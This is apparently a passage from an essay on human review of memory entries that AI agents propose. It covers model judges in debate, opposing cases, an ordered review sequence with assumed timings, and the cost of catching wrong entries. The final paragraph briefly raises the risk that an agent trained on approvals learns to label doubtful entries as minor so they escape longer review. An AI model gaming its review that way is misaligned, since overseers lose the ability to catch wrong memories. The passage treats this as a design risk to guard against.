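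A designer also can't safely hand the decision to another model. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Even with human judges, a designer needs to consider the order of the arguments. The researchers had both sides write at the same time because earlier work found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

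The lone advisers in these experiments were wrong about half the time, while most of an agent's proposed entries may be correct. If so, a model that always argues against storage would usually be arguing against a correct entry. People might then accept fewer errors but also reject more correct entries, as with two-sided explanations in fact-checking.

An opposing case is worth including only if it directs the reviewer to evidence they would otherwise miss. In the invented batch of 100 memories, adding a rationale raised the number of wrong entries approved from 8 to 11.4. If an opposing case only brought that number back to 8, the designer could get the same result by leaving the rationale out. For the staging entry, a useful opposing case could be one line: "The user wrote 'today' and gave lateness as the reason." A general statement such as "Preferences can change over time" would not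 direct the reviewer to any evidence, because it applies to any preference.

For memories that a whole team shares, a few colleagues could vote after reading both sides. When Carro and colleagues combined separate human judgments into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. However, voting takes several people's time, and a single session in the Covid-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, so few memory entries would justify a vote.

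### A review sequence for one memory

The evidence on order suggests showing the agent's words last. For the staging entry, the developer would first see their own message, "skip the staging tests today, we're late", with the messages around it. They would then write what, if anything, the agent should remember, perhaps "Nothing, this was only for today". After that, the screen would show the agent's entry, "User prefers to skip staging tests", next to the developer's line. The rationale about faster deployments would stay hidden unless the developer clicked a button.

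The mismatch would be obvious, whereas on an ordinary prompt the developer has to notice a missing word. The sequence could also catch entries that are true but unwanted. Someone who is job hunting probably wouldn't tell their email assistant to "remember that I'm looking for another job", so they might hesitate when the agent proposes it.

All the times below are assumptions for a short entry based on one chat message.

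| Step | What the reviewer does | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Reads the message and its context | 8 s |
| Own judgment | Writes one line | 12 s |
| Agent's entry | Compares it with the line and decides | 5 s |
| Rationale on request | Opens it for one entry in five, at 10 s each | 2 s on average |

The total is 27 seconds, compared with perhaps 8 seconds for an ordinary prompt with an entry and a rationale. Most of the benefit may come from showing just the source passage and the entry, which would take only 13 seconds. With the approval rates from the invented batch, this would cut the wrong entries approved from 11.4 to 4 per 100 proposals, and would take about 68 extra seconds for each one kept out. The reviewer would also reject four more correct entries.

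Writing a judgment and sometimes opening the rationale would add another 14 seconds per entry, or 23 minutes per 100. If this reduced wrong approvals by a further quarter, as forcing did in the meal experiment, it would keep out one more wrong entry per 100. If only 5% of proposals were wrong, keeping out one more would take about an hour and a half of extra review. Reviewers might also reject around five more correct entries per 100, partly because people who have already written "nothing" as their judgment may be reluctant to accept a good suggestion.

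The full sequence therefore makes sense only when the harm from a wrong entry could easily outweigh that, for example by letting later sessions skip tests, delete files, spend money or contact customers. It also suits preferences the agent has inferred, or suggestions the user never clearly accepted, better than facts with a cited line of code. For a preference for bullet points, the reviewer needs only the source passage and the entry. When a lesson comes from a long log, the reviewer can't quickly judge it from the source, so links to the relevant steps and a short opposing case would probably be a better use of the time.

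A designer could replace the written line with three buttons labeled "just this time", "from now on" and "nothing to remember". If choosing one took three seconds, the extra time per 100 entries would fall from 23 minutes to about eight, though a click may involve less thought and catch fewer errors. Software should decide which entries get the longer review, based on their scope and the actions they could affect. If the agent made that choice and developers trained it on approvals, it could learn to label doubtful entries as minor.
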